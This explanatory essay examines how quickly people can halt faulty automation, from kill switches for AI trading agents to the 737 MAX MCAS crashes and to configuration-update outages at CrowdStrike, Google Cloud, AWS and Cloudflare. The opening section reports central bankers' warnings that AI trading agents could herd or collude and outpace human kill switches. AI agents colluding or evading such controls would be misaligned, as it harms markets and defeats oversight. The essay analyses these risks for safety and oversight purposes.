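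Many AI systems could also make the same trade at once. Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned of such herding in February 2025, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). He returned to the subject in November 2026, describing traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Fed governor Lisa Cook said in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that generative AI in trading could make the financial system either more or less stable.

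Members of the Bank of England's expert group on AI observed that AI agents may shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers become harder to use (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Some also worried that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions. In March 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

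The Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether AI trading needs its own market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said it was unrealistic to rely on a person in the loop for every action an agent takes. The Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to learn which features of AI agents lead to herding. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, so these warnings are about a possible future and are not based on an actual crash.

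Warnings about AI in financial markets have since grown more frequent. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November 2026 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee also warned that month about agents at different firms reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

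Existing circuit breakers should still stop trading by AI agents on an exchange, because the breakers respond to prices and apply to every order. A pause is less certain to change what the agents do next. People can use a five-minute pause to find out that a price is wrong. Agents built on similar models might reach the same conclusion again and all sell when trading resumes. They might also learn to sell before prices reach a threshold, which would strengthen any magnet effect.

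A kill switch for AI traders alone would avoid halting everyone else, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from AI agents. Europe's requirement that firms trace each order to an algorithm, trader or client could help identify them. Switching off the agents would also remove their offers to buy. If those made up most of the offers to buy in the market, prices could collapse as they did in May 2010.

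## Flight crews and misbehaving flight automation

Unlike an exchange, which can pause trading while people find out what is wrong, pilots cannot pause a flight. If the automation misbehaves, they must control the aircraft while they look for the cause. They can usually switch off part of the automation, but then they have to fly safely without it.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how hard it can be for pilots to stop misbehaving automation in time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Together they killed 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Airbus aircraft have also pitched down by themselves, once so suddenly that passengers hit the ceiling before the pilots could act.

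### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

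MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. It worked as follows:

1. MCAS became active if a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the sensor showed a high angle.
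2. It turned the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. At low speed it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took a little over nine seconds.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, which also reset MCAS.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the reset, MCAS started again.

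Boeing assumed that pilots would keep using the trim switches until the aircraft was fully back in balance, so each activation would start from the same position. But if a pilot corrected only part of the movement, the next activation pushed the nose down further.

Pilots took longer to fully reverse a stabiliser movement than MCAS had taken to make it, because their switches moved the stabiliser more slowly when the flaps were up. During one activation on Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 1.5 degrees in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds of trim to move it back by 1.6 degrees.

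Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees each time, and the pilot restores only 1.5. The cockpit scale measures the stabiliser's position in one-degree units, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. If the stabiliser starts at 5.4 units, it reaches 1.5 units during the third activation, about 50 seconds after the first one began. Lion Air 610 started its final rapid descent at about 1.5 units. A pilot who restored the full 2.5 degrees each time could have kept countering MCAS indefinitely.

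On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. The pilots could still disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches beside the thrust levers, but they then had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

### The assumption of a three-second response

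Boeing followed guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds to any change in flight condition. Drivers also need about three seconds on average to take over from an automated car, but they usually know what to do.

FAA guidance on automatic flight systems divides a pilot's response to a failure into recognition and recovery. Recognition takes at least a second, and during a climb the pilot should not begin to recover until at least three seconds after that. The pilot must then be able to restore normal flight without dangerous manoeuvres and without using more than 75 pounds (34 kilograms) of force to pull with both hands.

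Boeing also assumed that pilots would easily recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself, hold the nose up with the column, and promptly trim to remove the force on the column. If the movement continued, it assumed they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which they were supposed to know by heart.

On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rules did not require the most detailed failure analyses for major hazards. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have identified single points of failure with serious effects, such as MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

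Boeing had tested its assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. But a false angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and cause alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault or these warnings. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

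The tests had other gaps. In 2012 Boeing's pilots tested MCAS with its stabiliser movement limited to 0.6 degrees, and in 2016 Boeing raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees. Boeing said it had reassessed the larger movement in the simulator, but according to KNKT's analysis, the tests never let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each one.

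### Lion Air 610

The left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway, and MCAS became active once the flaps were up. KNKT reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:20:35 | The stick shaker starts |
| 6:21:37 | The captain asks the first officer to carry out the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed |
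| 6:22:33 | The flaps are fully up, and MCAS pushes the nose down for about 10 seconds |
| 6:22:41 | The captain asks for the flaps to be extended again, a position in which MCAS cannot work |
| 6:25:17 | The first officer finds the airspeed checklist |
| 6:25:27 | The flaps are fully up again, and MCAS restarts |
| 6:30:54 | The first officer takes control at the captain's request |
| 6:31:54 | The flight recording ends |

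When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but he didn't use the trim switches until about ten seconds had passed and the activation had ended. KNKT found this delay understandable because he was reacting to the force on the column, not to MCAS itself, and at first he countered that force by pulling.

After the flaps came up for the second time, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, about once every 16 seconds. The captain usually interrupted it within three to seven seconds and trimmed the nose back up. He could do this without knowing why the nose kept dropping.

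Somebody had to understand that the stabiliser was moving by itself and use the cutout switches to end the activations. This took minutes rather than seconds, and the crew never managed it. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manuals or training. The first officer needed three minutes and 40 seconds to find the checklist the captain had asked for, which dealt with unreliable airspeed, not the stabiliser. Meanwhile the air traffic controller gave the crew eight heading changes, because they had reported a flight control problem but had not declared an emergency.

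Each time the captain fully corrected an activation, he gained more time to find the cause, but the corrections also took up his attention. Before he handed over control, he did not tell the first officer how much nose-up trim he was using.

The first officer used much less nose-up trim. In the last minute, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for 23 seconds in four activations, while he trimmed nose-up for about ten seconds. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (47 kilograms) of force but could not stop the descent. A fifth activation began a second before the recording ended.

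### The same fault the day before

Engineers in Denpasar had replaced the aircraft's left sensor on 28 October, and the replacement was misaligned. That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta as Lion Air 043 with the same fault and landed safely.

The captain noticed the stick shaker and the airspeed warning soon after take-off. He gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. As he looked down for the emergency handbook, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit as a passenger warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer pulled back and trimmed, but the stabiliser kept moving nose-down. After the third automatic movement, he said the column was too heavy to hold.

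The captain then decided that this was a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches about eight minutes after departure, two minutes and 22 seconds after he had reported an instrument failure to air traffic control. A few minutes later he turned the switches back on to see what would happen. The nose-down trim returned almost at once, and he turned them off again.

KNKT credits the third pilot with noticing the dive and the captain with recognising the problem and using the switches, although early news reports credited the third pilot with the remedy. A third person who was neither flying nor reading a checklist was probably a great help. The captain had also discussed the new sensor with an engineer before the flight, so he had some reason to suspect his instruments.

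Even this crew took far longer than three seconds to find the remedy. They also continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker running for about 96 minutes, which KNKT called highly unusual in combination with a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the stick shaker activated, and the crew continued to their destination on only five of them, including this one.

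After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. He considered the stick shaker a consequence of the other faults. The crew had also put the switches back in their normal position, so the engineer who inspected the aircraft could not see that anyone had used them. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the captain's online report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after Lion Air 610 crashed.

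One crew found a remedy in minutes, but the next crew did not learn about it in the seven and a half hours between the first crew's landing and the crash.

### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the 737 MAX flight manual. The revised text described repeated nose-down trim caused by a false sensor reading and included instructions for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

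Four months later, shortly after Ethiopian 302 took off, its left sensor suddenly began to read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, MCAS first activated at 8:40:00 local time. The activation lasted nine seconds. According to the NTSB's summary, the captain began to trim nose-up about three seconds after it ended, but corrected only part of the movement. MCAS started again five seconds after he stopped. He fully corrected the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first.

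At 8:40:35 the first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The crew had reached the right diagnosis about 35 seconds after the first activation, apparently much faster than the crew of Lion Air 043.

But the switches only stopped the stabiliser from moving, without returning it to a safe position, and they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. The first officer tried to move the stabiliser with the manual trim wheel and said it was not working. The aircraft was flying very fast, and at high speed the air pressing on the tail can make the wheel extremely hard to turn.

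About two and a half minutes later, the stabiliser again moved in response to the pilots' electric trim, which suggests they had turned the cutout switches back on. They trimmed nose-up twice, but only briefly. Five seconds later MCAS started again, and the aircraft dived. It crashed about 32 seconds after the pilots' last trim inputs.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
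| Difference between the sensors | About 21 degrees | About 21 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| First use of the cutout switches | About 8 minutes after departure | Apparently never | Roughly 35 to 40 seconds after the first activation |
| Trimming by hand afterwards | Worked | | Did not work |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

Disconnecting a faulty system is therefore not always enough to make the aircraft safe. The Ethiopian crew would have had a better chance if they had used electric trim to rebalance the aircraft before cutting power to the trim motor. The FAA's order mentioned this option, but only in a note after the main steps.

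### Qantas 72

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report on Qantas Flight 72 in 2011. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40:26, one of its three air data units began to send false values, including brief spikes in the angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast.

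Two minutes later, at 12:42:27, the nose suddenly dropped. The flight computers had treated the false spikes as real and commanded the aircraft to pitch down to prevent a stall. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. An A330's sidestick sends signals to the flight computers, which move the control surfaces, and the computers' command briefly overrode his.

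The aircraft then responded, and he regained control after it had lost 650 feet. At 12:45:08 it pitched down again, less steeply, and lost 400 feet. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, at 13:32.

At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Many had been standing or sitting without a seat belt. The ATSB recorded a vertical acceleration of about −0.8 g, so unrestrained people accelerated towards the ceiling at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, someone sitting 60 centimetres below a luggage bin would hit it in about 0.4 seconds, which is barely enough time to press a button in response to an expected signal and too little to fasten a seat belt.

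The pilots had two minutes between the first false data and the first pitch-down, but the warnings contradicted each other and none suggested that the aircraft was about to dive. The pilots could not have known that they needed to disconnect the faulty unit. They could have switched on the seat-belt sign as a precaution, which might have prevented some of the injuries.

Airbus later gave pilots a procedure for switching off a unit that failed in this way. When the same type of fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew followed the procedure and the aircraft did not pitch down.

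### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the loss of altitude as brief and limited, and said the autopilot had remained on throughout. The crew therefore had little to correct, and the injuries probably happened before the pilots could have acted.

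Airbus said on 28 November that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data used by the flight controls. It traced the weakness to a computer that controls the elevators, the movable tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down, and to a recent version of its software. EASA was more cautious and called a malfunction of this computer a possible contributing factor.

About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. EASA ordered airlines to fix them before their next flight, but allowed short flights without passengers to reach a repair site. Most needed only a rollback to the previous software version, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

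The repair was fast once it began, but the order for it came 29 days after the incident. In the meantime, airlines flew thousands of aircraft with the same weakness. Pilots could not have removed it in flight. Until Airbus traced the cause, airlines did not know which aircraft to ground.

### Comparing sensors and limiting authority

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always counter its stabiliser movements with the column alone.

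Comparing the two sensors' readings would have stopped MCAS on all three flights with faulty sensors. With only two sensors, however, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to disable the function. This is acceptable for MCAS because the aircraft rarely needs it.

A third sensor lets the computer reject a reading that disagrees with the other two, but this can also fail. The A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors. When one reading spiked, the flight computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as this period ended, they could treat it as valid. The ATSB found that this had happened only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus then changed how the computers processed the readings.

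Limiting how far an automatic system can move the controls, known as its authority, protects against faults that such comparisons miss. Under Boeing's original limit of 0.6 degrees, a single MCAS activation could have lasted only about two seconds. But the limit also has to cover repeated activations, because four uncorrected activations of 0.6 degrees move the stabiliser almost as far as one of 2.5 degrees.

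Strictly limiting a protective system can make it too weak for a real emergency. If an A330 is about to stall, for example, its computers may need to push the nose down sharply. Designers have to weigh the benefit of a strong response against the harm from a false activation.

### Clearer alerts and better training

Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to alert the crew when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20 per cent of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

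KNKT thought that the crew of Lion Air 043 would most likely have reported this alert, and that engineers would then have found the misaligned sensor before the next flight. The alert might not have saved Lion Air 610 once it was in the air, because the procedure for it did not tell pilots to take any action. Another warning might also have added to the confusion.

The NTSB therefore included in its seven recommendations to the FAA a call for systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts appear together. It compared the two MAX crashes with Air France 447, whose crew also could not connect a series of messages to the right procedure. It also wanted manufacturers of other airliners to check whether they had made similar assumptions about pilots.

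The FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the redesigned MAX. The Ethiopian 302 crash suggests that written instructions are not enough. The crew used the switches named in the revised manual, but by then the aircraft was far out of balance and flying too fast to trim by hand. Simulator practice would have given them a better chance to learn the order of the steps and how heavy the controls would feel.

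### Pilot skill or aircraft design

Some pilots think the MAX crews should have been able to cope. *Case Study Lion Air 610*, on Code7700, a website for professional pilots, describes the failure as apparently a simple case of runaway trim that was easy to counter with opposite trim, and notes that the crew did not seem to have tried to disable the trim. The best evidence for this view is Lion Air 043, whose crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft.

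KNKT also found weaknesses in how the crew of Lion Air 610 flew. The first officer did not carry out emergency steps he should have known by heart, and his training records mentioned difficulty handling the aircraft. The two pilots did not coordinate well. American investigators objected in 2022 that the final Ethiopian report on Ethiopian 302 included too little about the crew's performance. They agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures.

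Those who blame the design reply that an airliner should not depend on such a good response to a single faulty sensor. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes KNKT's finding that the assumptions about crew responses "turned out to be incorrect". The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, likewise said that neither crew had reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, he also stressed that the NTSB's 2019 report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report is therefore good evidence against Boeing's assumptions but provides little evidence about whether better pilots would have survived.

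Test pilots are probably a poor guide to what an average crew will do. HeraldNet's *Safety board Boeing should reconsider pilots response time* reports a suggestion that regular airline pilots also take part in the tests. It also cites Clint Balog, an expert on human performance in aviation, as saying that a cascade of alerts increases the load on pilots in an emergency.

Skill helps to explain why one Lion Air crew survived and the next did not, but the design explains why a misaligned sensor became an emergency at all. Changing the design can do more for safety than training. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and that one crew in ten fails to cope. A system that relies on one sensor then causes an accident once in a million flights. Training that halves the share of crews who fail reduces this to one in two million. If the system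 instead requires two independent sensors to show a high angle, both will be wrong on only one flight in ten billion, before counting the crews who would recover.

Sensors are not fully independent, because ice or a maintenance error can affect more than one at once, and software can mishandle correct readings. Pilots therefore still need the skill to deal with failures the designers did not foresee. On Qantas 72, even a highly skilled pilot could not have stopped the first pitch-down in time, but the captain had to recover from it and fly for another 50 minutes with computers he could no longer trust.

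## Software updates that spread before they can be recalled

Airlines had to put the earlier software back on the Airbus A320 one aircraft at a time. Most computers are much easier to reach. A company that runs an internet service or protects customers' computers can send a change, including a faulty one, to millions of machines within seconds or minutes, because the machines stay connected to it or regularly check for new instructions.

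Recalling a faulty update takes longer than spreading it, because engineers at first see only symptoms, such as crashes or failed requests, and have to work out which recent change caused them. A machine that has crashed may also be unable to receive the repair.

Companies usually release new program code cautiously. They have been less careful with configuration data (the settings, rules and lists that the code reads while it runs), which they often send everywhere at once. Bad configuration data set off all five outages described here.

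### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The American security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early each time the computer boots. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

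CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not stage its "Rapid Response Content", the rules the sensor uses to detect suspicious behaviour, and customers could not delay these rules even if they stayed on an older sensor version. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the rules as configuration data, not code, that lets the company respond quickly to new threats.

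In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect attacks that used the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). A rule that used the 21st field would make the sensor read memory past the end of the list, which would crash Windows.

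Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

- CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to read the missing one.
- A stress test in March used a rule designed to match any value, and the sensor passed.
- The first four rules, released in March and April, also had a wildcard in that field and worked normally.
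- The program that validated new rules assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved a rule that needed all of them.

CrowdStrike released two more rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, and one of them used the 21st field. Computers that received that rule crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of an exchange between programs. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. It did not say in its preliminary review how much of that time it spent noticing the crashes, finding the cause or preparing the withdrawal.

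Microsoft estimated that the update had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That is an average of 109,000 a minute before it was withdrawn. At that rate, withdrawing the update after ten minutes would still have left more than a million machines broken. The number would probably have been higher, because computers already online are likely to have received the file first.

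The withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet downloaded the update. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, because the sensor read the faulty file from disk before they could download a replacement. Somebody usually had to start each machine in a reduced mode of Windows and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. Microsoft published instructions and sent hundreds of staff to help, according to its *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

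If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a year's work for a thousand people. The actual repairs went much faster because thousands of organisations fixed their own machines at the same time. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 per cent of its earlier level. This figure includes computers that never crashed, so it doesn't show what share of the crashed ones were working again.

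### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents out computing services, which customers' programs use by sending requests. A Google program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces in full Google's account of how Service Control failed.

On 29 May Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, somebody made such a change and accidentally left some fields blank. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region.

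Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had already built a "red button" to turn the new check off, but they needed until about minute 25 to get it ready and until minute 40 to finish rolling it out, so three quarters of the response time came after they had found the cause.

Most regions then began to recover, but in the larger ones all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random time before retrying, and longer after each failed attempt. Service Control had no such delay, so engineers had to restart it gradually. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in us-central1, the slowest region.

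Customers had trouble finding out what had happened. The outage had disabled Google's status page, so Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata first posted about the problem roughly 42 minutes after it started, by which time Google had finished rolling out the switch.

### Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025

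The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, when two copies of an automated process interfered with each other.

Many AWS services depend on a database service called DynamoDB. Computers find it through DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* describes a program called the Planner that regularly makes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install these plans in DNS. The copies work independently so that if one fails, the others can continue.

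1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then met unusually long delays while installing it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor installed the latest.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not check again whether its plan was still newer.
4. The second Enactor was deleting old plans to tidy up, and deleted this one while it was in use. DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region now led nowhere.

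New connections failed immediately. The deletion also left the records inconsistent, so no Enactor could install another plan and people had to repair the damage by hand. They traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and restored the records after two hours and 37 minutes. Some computers had stored the empty record and needed up to 15 more minutes to connect.

Other systems took much longer to recover. AWS can start a customer's virtual server on a physical machine only if it holds a current "lease" on that machine, a time-limited claim it must keep renewing. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the night. When DynamoDB came back, the lease manager tried to renew so many at once that requests timed out before it could finish them and then went back into the queue.

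Engineers had no procedure for this situation. They tried several remedies and then, at 4:14 a.m., began limiting new work and restarting some of the lease manager's machines, which cleared the queues. New virtual servers did not start normally again until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DNS records were repaired.

AWS's health checks, an automatic safeguard, added to the damage. They tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, wrongly marked working equipment as faulty, and took it out of service. This left some customers with too little capacity. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. It is adding a limit on how much capacity the checks can remove. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

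### Cloudflare, 18 November and 5 December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. Every five minutes, one of its databases produced a file to help distinguish automated visitors from human ones, and Cloudflare quickly sent this file to all its servers. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions, which caused duplicate entries in the file. The file usually had about 60 entries, and the servers' software had room for 200. The new file had more than 200, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it (Cloudflare, 2025).

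According to Cloudflare's timeline, the first customer errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Engineers then spent two hours pursuing the wrong explanations. Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, so each query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database ran it. As a result, the network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence.

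By 13:37 Cloudflare's engineers were confident that the file was the cause. They stopped distributing new copies at 14:24 and deployed a good version by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06. Cloudflare later said the serious failures lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with this timeline.

The December outage began while Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. React's developers had given the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to TechInformed. Cloudflare was releasing its main protective change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle that change, so engineers turned the tool off. Cloudflare (2025) reported that they did this through a system that updates every server within seconds.

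Cloudflare engineers used a kill switch designed to disable faulty rules quickly. It had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The change was live everywhere within a minute, at 08:48 UTC, and websites accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic began returning errors. Automated alerts arrived two minutes later. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal took a minute to reach all the servers.

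In both outages, Cloudflare's security systems locked some engineers out of the tools they needed. Some internal tools also depended on the network that had failed.

### Where the time went

| Outage | Time to spread | Detected after | Cause found after | Main fix after | Full recovery after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Up to 78 minutes, as computers connected | | | 78 minutes | More than a week |
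| Google Cloud | Seconds | Under 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | Up to 2 h 40 min |
| AWS | Immediate | Almost immediately | 50 minutes | 2 h 37 min | About 14 h 30 min |
| Cloudflare, November | Minutes | 3 minutes | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 2 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, December | 1 minute | 3 minutes | | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

Faster alarms would have saved at most about three minutes in the last four cases. Cloudflare lost most of its time in November to a wrong diagnosis. Google identified the cause early but was slow to apply the fix. AWS had repaired the original fault long before its other systems recovered.

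Engineers can sometimes save time by rolling back recent changes before they know which one caused the failure. Cloudflare changed its database permissions 23 minutes before the first customer errors, so a rollback might have shortened the November outage. It would not have helped AWS, where nobody had made a change to undo. At Knight Capital, a rollback probably spread the fault to more servers.

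### How a staged rollout limits the damage

A staged rollout gives people more time to stop a faulty update before most of the harm occurs. The company sends a change to a small share of its machines, often called the canary group, and waits. If those machines keep working normally, it widens the release step by step. CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules this way and waits after each step.

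An automatic health check compares measurements such as crashes, failed requests and response times with their normal values, and stops the release if they cross a preset limit, much as a circuit breaker stops trading. It should also count machines that have stopped reporting, because a crashed computer can't report an error. An automatic rollback then restores the previous version without waiting for an engineer to find the cause.

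Before its outages, Cloudflare already required each team releasing program code to define in advance which measurements would show that a release had failed and what should happen next. *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published that December, committed the company to doing the same for configuration data.

Suppose a company has 10 million machines to update, and the update breaks every machine that installs it. The company updates 1 per cent of them first and waits an hour. If the fault shows within 20 minutes and an automatic health check stops the release, the update reaches 100,000 machines instead of the 10 million that a simultaneous release would have reached. If the check fails, the company still has at least 40 minutes before the next stage, enough time for a person to stop the release.

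The benefit depends on how soon the fault shows. If the company widens the release to 10 per cent after one hour, 50 per cent after two and everyone after three, the exposure grows as follows:

| Fault detected after | Machines exposed in stages | Machines exposed at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 90 minutes | 1 million | 10 million |
| 2.5 hours | 5 million | 10 million |
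| 4 hours | 10 million | 10 million |

CrowdStrike's faulty rule would have been easy to catch in a staged release, because it crashed computers soon after they received it. If the first stage had contained 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have needed repair instead of 8.5 million. Somebody would still have had to fix those 85,000 by hand, because they could no longer download an automatic rollback.

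Servers can also limit the damage from bad data. Under Cloudflare's new rules, a server that cannot read a new file should keep using the last good one, which engineers call "failing stale". If it has no good file, it may "fail open", letting traffic through unchecked. Failing open would have kept most websites running in November, but an attacker could then bypass the check by making it fail. Cloudflare therefore decides for each service whether to fail open or block traffic.

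### Whether security updates can wait

Delaying the rollout of a security update by an hour leaves most of a company's customers open to attack for that hour. Once the update is public, attackers may be able to work out from it which flaw it fixes. Cloudflare similarly said that it sent its bot-detection file everywhere every few minutes because the people who run malicious bots change their methods quickly.

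Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates are faulty, how fast attacks spread, and how much worse a break-in is than a crash. If attackers break into 1,000 of 10 million unprotected machines every hour, holding back the update from 99 per cent of them for an hour allows about 990 extra break-ins. But if the update is faulty, the same delay saves 9.9 million machines from crashing. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, the delay is worthwhile when more than one update in 10,000 is faulty. That threshold rises to one in 100 if a break-in is 100 times as harmful.

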